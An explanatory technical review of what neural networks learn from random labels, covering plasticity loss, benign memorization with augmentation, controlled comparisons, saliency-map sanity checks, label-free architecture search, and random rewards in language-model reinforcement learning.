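The size of the weights also matters. When Lyle and colleagues repeatedly redrew CIFAR-10 labels over 15 million training steps, the weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. But no single measurement explains all cases. In the 2023 paper, they trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Large weights and large numbers of inactive neurons were each associated with higher plasticity in some tasks and lower plasticity in others. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest that fit on one graphics processor lost some.

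In Lyle and colleagues' 2024 experiments, networks that had lost plasticity shared one feature: their gradients for different images were more alike than a new network's, so correcting the output for one image also changed the outputs for many others. In the earlier two-image example, opposite labels took 19 times as long to fit as equal ones because the two images' gradients were so similar. Random labels often assign different classes to images with similar gradients, which makes them a sensitive test of this problem.

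Recent work therefore uses random labels to measure plasticity. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses repeated memorization of randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images to test methods that keep layers from stretching some directions much more than others. It reports that these methods outperform competing ones. *Local Redundancy* (2026) measures a network's plasticity by how well it could fit random labels on synthetic images. The paper proves that the average squared gradient on these images gives a lower bound on this measure, so one can estimate plasticity without training the network on a second task. The measure predicted performance on later tasks better than existing measures did.

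### Why can one reshuffle help and many hurt?

In Yu and Guth's experiments, a network that had memorized one set of random labels learned the next set faster. The number of reshuffles can't be the only difference between these experiments and the plasticity tests, because the network of Pondenkandath and colleagues kept its advantage over several reshuffles. The plasticity tests also train for much longer. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a network saw each image 20,000 times, while Yu and Guth's networks needed only a few dozen epochs of pre-training to learn the next set much faster.

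Over such long runs, a change that helps at first can become harmful. For the single neuron with outgoing weight a described earlier, a gradient step on the incoming weights changes the output by −ηδa²‖x‖². With a squared-error loss, δ is the error itself, so each step multiplies the error by

1 − ηa²‖x‖².

If η‖x‖² is 0.1, this factor is 0.9 for a = 1 and 0.1 for a = 3, so the larger weight makes learning much faster. But for a = 5, the factor is −1.5, and the error grows with each step. In networks with normalization layers, larger weights receive smaller gradients, so weight growth can slow training instead. This fits the steady decline that Lyle and colleagues saw in such networks.

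Silent neurons can also accumulate. If each change of labels permanently silenced 5% of the remaining active neurons, a network would have 95% of its neurons active after one change but only 8% after 50. A wide network could lose many neurons before its training slowed down, which would explain why width helps both in these sequences and after a single round of pre-training.

Lyle and colleagues' most successful remedy for silent neurons and oversized weights combined layer normalization, which keeps the inputs to neurons in a useful range, with a small penalty on large weights. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on sequences of 20 tasks made from CIFAR-10, redrawing the labels every 75,000 steps. Accuracy tended to rise over the sequence instead of falling. Networks may therefore learn something reusable from these tasks even without the remedy,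 with silent neurons and oversized weights hiding the benefit. A direct test would vary only the number of reshuffles, keeping the architecture, the optimizer and the total number of training steps the same.

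## Why do useful features appear when the images are augmented?

A ResNet-18 that memorized random labels without data augmentation separated the true classes worse than an untrained network. When Anagnostidis and colleagues repeated the training with augmentation, it separated them far better than an untrained network. The labels were still random, so the extra information came from the augmentation, in which every altered copy of a photograph kept that photograph's label.

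### Benign memorization

Each network had an encoder, which was a ResNet-18 or a VGG-11 without its final layer, and a projector, which turned the encoder's output into class scores. The projector was a fully connected network with one very wide hidden layer. Each image had a fixed random label, but the network received a newly altered copy of the image at every step. The alterations were random crops (some covering only 8% of the image), horizontal flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. Anagnostidis and colleagues also used mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions.

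After training, they removed the projector and tested the encoder's outputs with the same nearest-neighbour probe they had used in the runs without augmentation. The table gives the accuracy in percent. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Encoder | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels | True labels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
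| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 44.3 | 15.0 | 71.9 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 18.9 | 6.0 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 59.0 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-11 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 34.6 | 43.8 |

All the trained networks fitted the labels of their unaltered training images perfectly. Anagnostidis and colleagues use the term benign memorization for cases where a network fits random labels while its encoder becomes better at separating the true classes than it was before training. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, augmentation raised the accuracy by 64 percentage points with random labels and by only 8 with true ones. A linear probe gave similar results, and features learned on CIFAR-10 also helped classify images from other datasets.

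Training took much longer than usual. For about 3,000 epochs, or nearly 600,000 updates, neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved. Then both improved rapidly.

Anagnostidis and colleagues fitted a nearest-neighbour probe to each layer twice, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. Throughout the encoder, the probe recognized the true classes better than in an untrained network but predicted the random labels no better than chance. The reverse was true in the projector. The researchers suggest that the encoder became insensitive to the augmentations because convolutional layers are better suited to this than fully connected ones. When the projector was too narrow, the network could not fit the random labels in the available time. Widening it beyond that point improved the encoder's features.

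There seem to be no independent replications with fully random labels. In a related experiment, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a convolutional network with crops and flips. Completely memorizing the random labels did little harm to the network's test accuracy.

### More copies than the network can store

Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute benign memorization to the network's limited capacity, which they define as the largest number of examples it can fit in a given number of training steps, whatever their labels. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 has enough capacity to memorize CIFAR-10's 50,000 images one by one. With B altered copies of each image, there are 50,000 × B examples. Once that number exceeds the network's capacity, it can fit the labels only by treating copies of the same image alike.

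To test this, they prepared a fixed set of B augmented copies of each image. In one experiment, every copy had its own random label, so recognizing that two copies came from the same image did not help. Fitting the labels became harder as B grew, and when B was large enough, the network failed to fit them within 980,000 updates. In the other experiment, all the copies of an image shared a label. As B grew, the probe's accuracy rose above that of the untrained network and then levelled off.

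The network in the first experiment may have failed because memorizing the copies was too slow, rather than because it had no room for them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that the time transformers need to memorize a dataset grows steeply with f, the fraction of their capacity that the dataset fills. For f between 2% and 51%, the time was about 12 × exp(11.1f) epochs, or about 37 epochs at 10% of capacity and 3,100 at 50%. If convolutional networks behave similarly, learning to ignore the alterations could become faster than memorizing every copy long before the copies fill the network's capacity.

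Mixup may also discourage memorization. Becker and colleagues found that, in networks trained on true labels, mixup reduced but did not eliminate their additional output layer's ability to predict random labels.

A network that ignores the alterations has far fewer examples to fit. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies networks whose output stays exactly the same when an image is shifted. Such a network cannot give two shifted copies of an image different labels, so all the copies count as one example. Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size such a network needs to fit two classes. The bound depends on how the classes are arranged, not on the number of images. But they construct the networks with a special algorithm, so the proof doesn't explain why gradient descent would find an invariant solution.

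Anagnostidis and colleagues also tested whether their networks had become invariant to the alterations. They divided the average distance between the representations of two altered copies of the same image by the average distance between those of two different images. The ratio is 0 if the network represents both copies identically, and 1 if the copies are as far apart as two different images. The table compares this ratio with the probe's accuracy for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

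| Training | Distance ratio | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 40.6 |
| Random labels | 0.989 | 12.4 |
| Random labels, augmented | 0.680 | 76.2 |
| True labels | 0.912 | 83.6 |
| True labels, augmented | 0.691 | 91.3 |

Augmentation made the network about equally invariant with random and true labels. But invariance isn't necessary for good features. The network trained on true labels without augmentation was less invariant than the untrained one, yet the probe reached 83.6% accuracy on its features. Training on true labels directly rewards a network for grouping different photographs of frogs together, whereas with random labels the grouping has to arise indirectly. Once the network ignores position, size and colour, the remaining differences between images are presumably more closely related to their classes.

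### The part of the loss that contains no labels

Anagnostidis and colleagues trained with squared error, which splits exactly into two parts. Suppose an image has the label y (a list with a 1 for its class and 0 for the others), the network's outputs for its B copies are f₁ to f_B, and their average is f̄. Then

(1/B) Σₐ ‖fₐ − y‖² = (1/2B²) Σₐ,ᵦ ‖fₐ − fᵦ‖² + ‖f̄ − y‖².

For example, if the target for an output is 1 and the network produces 0.6 for one copy and 1.0 for the other, the average squared error is 0.08. Half of this comes from the difference between the two outputs, and half from the difference between their average, 0.8, and the target.

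The disagreement term contains no labels, so minimizing it encourages the same invariance whether the labels are random or true. Many methods of self-supervised learning, which trains networks without human labels, minimize this term directly. A network could make the term zero by giving every image the same output. The label term prevents this, and can do so equally well with random labels, because it requires different outputs for images with different labels.

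In the single-weight-vector model used earlier to explain alignment, augmentation shrinks the weights along the directions it alters, so the model relies less on them. Without augmentation, long training on random labels brings the weight w_s along a principal component with data variance s to b_s/s, where b_s is the chance covariance between the labels and that component. If augmentation adds fresh noise of variance τ along the component at every step, the expected loss increases by ½τw_s² and the weight settles at b_s/(s + τ). With s = 1 and τ = 9, the weight is a tenth as large as it would be without augmentation. The random labels still determine its sign.

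The label term also does some harm because it makes the outputs of unrelated images, such as a frog and a truck, more similar if they happen to have the same random label. With ten labels, each CIFAR-10 image shares its label with about 5,000 others, most of them from different classes. When Anagnostidis and colleagues increased the number of random labels, fewer images shared each one, and the probe's accuracy rose. Accuracy was highest when every image had its own label.

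### Why new photographs of the same class do not help

Anagnostidis and colleagues tested whether altered copies help because they belong to the same class as the original. If so, new photographs of that class might work even better. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they replaced the altered copies with 50 independent photographs of the same true class, all with the original's label. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

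| Copies of each image | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Altered copies | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| 50 independent images of the same class | 82.7 | 12.4 |

With true labels, the new photographs worked almost as well as the full training set. With random labels, they were almost useless.

A network can recognize a cropped and flipped photograph as a version of the original and give it the same label. But 50 different frogs labelled "ship" share no visible feature that distinguishes them from another 50 frogs labelled "truck". The network can fit these labels only by memorizing each photograph separately, and it has enough capacity to do this for 50,000 photographs.

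If there were only ten random labels, recognizing a frog would hardly help the network predict the image's label, even with an unlimited supply of new photographs. Each class contains about 100 of the 1,000 original images, so each label would typically apply to between 7% and 13% of the class. If each original image had its own label instead, recognizing a frog would narrow the possibilities from 1,000 labels to about 100, so learning the classes would help the network considerably.

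### Augmentations contain human knowledge

Random labels are independent of the original photographs, but all augmented copies of a photograph share the same label. The network can therefore still learn which changes to ignore, and people determine those changes when they choose the augmentations. If they choose crops, flips and colour changes, the network learns to give a ship the same label when it is moved, mirrored or recoloured.

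Anagnostidis and colleagues showed this in a toy example where some coordinates of each input depended on its class and the others were noise. The augmented copies differed only in the noise coordinates. They trained a linear encoder on random labels, followed by a projector that could store only a limited number of reference points. Useful features appeared when there were too many copies to store. But the researchers had to know which coordinates were noise to design the augmentation. If they had altered the class coordinates instead, the limit on storage would have led the encoder to discard the class information.

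*An Analysis of Self-supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples* (2026) formally assumes that the directions in which augmentation changes the features are irrelevant to the later task. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails. They trained the same network twice on MNIST digits with a self-supervised method, changing only the augmentations. With padding, colour inversion, rotation and cropping, a linear probe recognized 99.6% of the digits. With vertical flips, rotation, cropping and random erasing, it recognized 62.1%, and the images formed groups based on handwriting, such as line thickness. Vertical flips destroy much of what identifies a digit but leave line thickness unchanged.

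The best augmentations also depend on what the images show. For microscope images of cells, Bendidi and colleagues found that strong rotations worked much better than the usual random crops, which can cut off important parts of a cell.

Augmentation can supply a lot of information. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports that self-supervised training on a single photograph can produce good general features with enough augmentation, although the deeper layers are still worse than those trained with labels.

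But with enough data, a network may need much less help of this kind. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, a method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of an image. In one experiment, they applied the same colour changes to all the views of an image. This made the training data more varied without rewarding the network for ignoring colour, and it kept most of the benefit of augmentation. They conclude that augmentation helps large models mainly by adding variety and only secondarily by enforcing invariance. In another, they used only crops and masking (hiding parts of the image), and a linear probe reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

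This conclusion may not apply to random labels, where the capacity argument requires both more examples and the same label for all copies of an image. Choosing to use crops and masking is also still a judgement that different parts of a photograph belong together.

### Arbitrary targets as a training method

Researchers used arbitrary labels with augmentation to learn features well before the work on benign memorization. In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues cut small patches from unlabelled photographs and treated each patch as its own class. They created up to a few hundred copies of each patch by shifting, scaling and rotating it and changing its colours and contrast. A convolutional network, the Exemplar-CNN, then learned to identify which patch each copy came from.

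A linear classifier using features from the largest network reached 74.2% accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The best earlier method that learned features without labels had reached 64.5%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 84.3%, compared with 92.0% for the best method at the time that was trained with labels.

Accuracy rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 100 per patch. Shifting the patches and changing their colour and contrast mattered most, while rotating and scaling them had little effect. Accuracy also rose with the number of patches, but only up to about 8,000 in a small network. Beyond that, more and more patches looked nearly the same but had different labels, so the task became too hard. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also recognized that invariance can be a drawback, since a network that learns to ignore colour may be unable to tell a black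 panther from a puma.

Anagnostidis and colleagues point out that their task is harder than Exemplar-CNN's, because they assign each of ten labels to unrelated images, while Exemplar-CNN gives each patch its own label. *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (2023) simplifies Exemplar-CNN by using each image's position in the dataset as its label. *DIET-CP* (2025) uses these labels to continue training existing vision models on as few as 1,000 images.

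In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that this kind of training can recover the hidden factors behind the images, such as the position and size of an object. In their model, the factors form a point on a sphere, and the points for each class, here an image and its altered copies, scatter around a common centre. Under these assumptions, a network that minimizes the cross-entropy loss perfectly learns features that match the factors up to a linear transformation, even though the labels are only image numbers. In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the features explained about 99% of the variation in the factors.

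The theorem assumes that copies of an image vary in the same way as other images of its class. These "ideal" copies failed in the experiment with ten random labels, but they work in the theorem's setting because each image has its own label, so recognizing the class narrows down the possible labels. The theorem doesn't cover labels shared by images of different classes, so it can't explain benign memorization with ten labels.

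In *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, Bojanowski and Joulin (2017) replaced each ImageNet image's class label with a different random point on a sphere and trained an AlexNet to produce that point. Every three epochs, they also swapped points between images in the same batch to bring the targets closer to the network's current outputs. The points were random, but these swaps made their assignment depend on the images, so they were no longer random labels in the strict sense.

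A classifier trained on the network's convolutional features reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 12.0% for random features. Here too, the researchers had to decide what the network should ignore. They randomly cropped and flipped the images, and they replaced the colours with differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels because the network might otherwise have grouped images by colour.

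Arbitrary targets can produce useful features even without augmentation if they are calculated from the images. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023), a network learned to imitate the outputs of an untrained network with random weights, and its features then separated the true classes better than before. An untrained network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so these targets contain information about the images that random labels lack. *LingSante-Pulse* (2026) applies a related idea to physiological signals by training a model to predict random functions of their waveforms, frequencies and rhythms.

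## How can one tell whether a structure comes from the inputs, the optimizer or the labels?

A trained network's weights depend on the images, the labels, the architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer. To find out which of these produces a given structure, researchers can change one at a time and check whether the structure changes.

### The comparisons

The reference run in the table below trains a network on photographs with fixed random labels, using stochastic gradient descent. Each of the other rows changes one part of this setup. The last column applies the scheme to the covariance of the first-layer weights.

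| Condition | What the comparison with the reference run isolates | First-layer weight covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run | – | Unequal variances, roughly along the principal components of the patches |
| No training | Everything that training adds | Equal variance in all directions |
| Random pixels instead of photographs | The structure of the images | Equal variance in all directions (predicted) |
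| True labels instead of random ones | The relation between images and labels | Similar to the reference run |
| Rotated inputs | A preference for the pixel axes | Rotates with the inputs (predicted) |
| Adam instead of gradient descent | The optimizer | Unknown, and alignment may fail |

Maennel and colleagues measured the covariance for random and true labels on CIFAR-10. The two predictions follow from their Proposition 1. Together, the rows suggest that the images determine the directions in which the weights vary. Gradient descent preserves these directions because it commutes with rotations.

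Rotating the inputs means multiplying each patch's list of pixel values by a fixed orthogonal matrix, which mixes the pixels rather than turning the picture. Doing this after the image has been cut into patches also works when the patches overlap. Under gradient descent, the weights trained on rotated inputs should have the same distribution as those trained on the original inputs, apart from the rotation. Any other systematic difference must come from the optimizer or the initial weights.

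A structure can also depend on several causes together. In the model with a single weight vector, changing the labels from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 would quadruple the variance of the weights along every component, so the eigenvalue map would keep its shape. If all the labels were zero, the weights would never move and there would be no map. The labels are therefore necessary for the structure, but they don't determine its shape.

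Random pixels have none of the images' structure, so the comparison can't show which part of that structure matters. Normally distributed noise is a useful intermediate condition because an experimenter can choose its covariance and leave out all other structure. Maennel and colleagues trained networks on such noise with 30 different variances and found a map that rises and then falls, so unequal input variances are enough to produce that shape.

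### What can mislead

By Attri and Guth's formula, a network needs about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on 50,000 true labels and 36 on random ones. If researchers stop each run at 95%, the network with random labels has made three times as many updates. In the single-vector model, the eigenvalue map peaks at a data variance of s = 1.26/t, so tripling the training time t moves the peak to a third of that variance even if nothing else changes. If the runs stop after the same number of updates, one network has fitted its labels and the other hasn't. Comparing the networks both ways is safer.

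The size of the weights can differ too, and Yu and Guth recommend accounting for this in all transfer experiments. The misalignment score avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on their scale.

A third problem is that random labels make the task harder. Using fewer randomly labelled images could compensate, but chance correlations between labels and inputs are larger in a small training set, so this would change another cause of the structure.

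A difference between two conditions means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeated runs of the same condition. For example, the leading weight eigenvectors of two groups of 30 networks, all trained on random labels, differed by 13 degrees. An experimenter with only one group per condition could easily have attributed a difference that size to the labels.

### Random labels are not a neutral baseline

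Even in perfectly matched runs, a network trained on random labels still has to fit them. It must memorize them rather than learn a pattern, and memorization changes the network in its own way. For example, a nearest-neighbour probe on a ResNet-18 reached 40.6% accuracy before training, 12.4% after training on random labels and 83.6% after training on true ones. True labels appear to add 71 percentage points when compared with random labels, but only 43 when compared with the untrained network. The 28-point difference is the accuracy lost through memorization.

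Evolutionary biologists have a more neutral baseline than training on random labels. The ratio dN/dS compares the rates at which protein-changing and silent mutations accumulate in a gene, adjusted for the number of places where each kind can occur. Silent mutations leave the protein unchanged, so selection barely affects them. If protein-changing mutations accumulate at a fifth of the silent rate, selection has probably removed about four fifths of them. Training on random labels is more like selecting a gene for a different function, because every update still serves to lower the loss.

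Redrawing the labels at every step comes closer to a neutral baseline, since the network has no fixed labels to memorize. But the updates still change the weights, and in Yu and Guth's experiments redrawn labels slowed later training.

### Do saliency maps depend on the labels?

A saliency map marks the pixels in an image that matter most to a network's output. The simplest kind is the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation calculates this gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

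"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, once with true labels and once with shuffled ones, until training accuracy was above 95%. It then compared the two networks' saliency maps for the same test images. The paper argues that a map that stays the same when the labels are shuffled can't explain anything about the relation between images and labels.

The plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input also kept the digit's shape, although many of their values changed sign. On MNIST the shape is almost certain to survive, because the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero.

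In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, and the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They compare the method to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that needs no training, and show how the architecture alone can produce edges. Suppose a network applies one random 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even without training.

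Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the results depend on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and so might a map for an untrained one. One then can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are. They designed tasks where the correct maps for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each input was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both produced clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks.

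Yona and Greenfeld tested only random weights, but their objection should also apply to shuffled labels. A network that memorizes an arbitrary label for each digit image still has to use the digit, because nothing else distinguishes one image from another. A saliency map that is the same for the true-label and shuffled-label networks may therefore be correct for both. The shuffled-label test is more informative when the true labels depend on only part of the image.

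### Choosing an architecture without true labels

Neural architecture search automatically selects a network design from many candidates, usually by their accuracy on validation images. *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* (Liu, Dollár and colleagues, 2020) trained 500 designs on tasks with and without human labels and found that the two rankings were highly correlated. The tasks without human labels, such as predicting how an image had been rotated, still had targets that depended on the images. *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2021) replaced these targets with fixed random labels.

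They built one large network that contained all the candidate designs, with shared weights, and trained one randomly chosen design at each step. Validation accuracy is useless after training on random labels, so they scored each design by the angle between its initial weights V₀ and its trained weights V:

angle = arccos(⟨V₀, V⟩ / (‖V₀‖ ‖V‖)).

The angle doesn't depend on the size of the weights. The researchers chose the design with the largest angle because they hypothesized that designs that train quickly also tend to be accurate.

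The test used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 designs whose accuracy after ordinary training is already known. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the known accuracies. This is the share of pairs of designs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 0.5 means 75% of pairs are ranked correctly. The last column gives the accuracy of the selected design after ordinary training. ImageNet16-120 is a reduced version of ImageNet.

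| Labels during the search | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Validation accuracy | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 92.11 |
| True | Angle | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 93.76 |
| Random | Validation accuracy | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 80.60 |
| Random | Angle | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 93.45 |

The search with random labels ranked the designs better than the standard method in the first row, but only because it used a better score. When both searches used the angle as the score, true labels gave a higher correlation on all three datasets. True labels therefore help to rank designs, though a search can find good ones without them.

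The ranking also depends on training, because the formula for the angle doesn't favour good designs by itself. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the angle between two sets of random initial weights, the selected designs reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than the 92.09% from picking the best of 100 random designs by validation accuracy.

It is less clear whether the angle measures how quickly a design can fit its labels. When Zhang and colleagues drew new random labels at every step, so that no design could memorize them, the selected designs were about as accurate as before on CIFAR-10 (93.65%) and CIFAR-100 (71.45%, compared with 70.71%). On ImageNet16-120, accuracy fell from 43.70% to 27.51%. Reshuffling the true labels at every step should have nearly the same effect as drawing new ones, yet it gave only 61.59% on CIFAR-100, with a spread of 6.57 points over three runs. Zhang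 and colleagues conclude that redrawn labels make the method unstable. The CIFAR results suggest that the angle can be informative even when a design can't fit its labels. All these searches used real images. Running the search on random pixels would test whether the images are needed.

### Random rewards for language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with flawed or meaningless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before this training,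 it solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (probability 0.5) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards differ from fixed random labels in two ways. Each new answer gets a new random reward, so there is nothing to memorize, and the model starts from pre-trained weights. Any improvement must therefore come from the training algorithm and from what the model could already do.

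The model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, roughly half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly. When they made the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4% without any training. Doing the same with models from other families lowered most of their scores.

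Correct rewards produced a similar gain in a partly different way. The share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

#### How clipping can favour likely answers

Random rewards should have no effect on average. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. It makes the answer's tokens (words or parts of words) more likely if the reward is above average and less likely if it is below. If the rewards are random, these increases and decreases cancel out.

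GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training, which breaks this balance. Let r be the token's new probability divided by its old one. When r is above 1 + ε, good rewards no longer raise it but bad ones still lower it, so random rewards lower it on average. When r is below 1 − ε, bad rewards no longer lower it but good ones still raise it, so random rewards raise it on average. Between these limits, the average effect is zero.

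*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of clipping with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to exceed the upper limit, which is impossible, so on average it is never pushed down. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and usually stays between them, so it gets little push either way. On this account, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

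When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. But the results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs without clipping still improved. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they name clipping as the explanation and add that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in ability.

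#### Was the model recalling the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model from another family, did so in 3.8%. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set.

They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They conclude that random rewards merely help the model retrieve memorized answers, which clipping favours because the model is already likely to give them.

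The evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The new problems were long calculations, and the correct reward measured how close an answer was instead of giving a 1 or 0, so the task changed along with the contamination. New problems similar to those in MATH-500 would be a better control. Recall also can't explain everything, since Shao and colleagues report that the model still solved familiar problems after their numbers were changed. On AIME 2025, held after the models' training data ended, flawed and random rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

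The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain only brought it back to that level. Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. A 21.4-point gain from random rewards is much less surprising if an irrelevant prompt can raise the score nearly as much.

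#### Later replies

Random rewards usually failed to help models outside the Qwen family, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that flawed rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The Llama model's answers to these puzzles did not show Qwen's reliance on code, so such training might also strengthen other habits.

The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the bias from clipping provides a meaningful learning signal. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists three competing explanations: clipping that strengthens existing habits, contamination, and the general strength of the model. Supporters of the third argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that models other than Qwen also improve. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping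 settings. To settle it, researchers would have to switch clipping on and off in the same model, with the same prompt and many random seeds, and test the model on problems written after its training cutoff.
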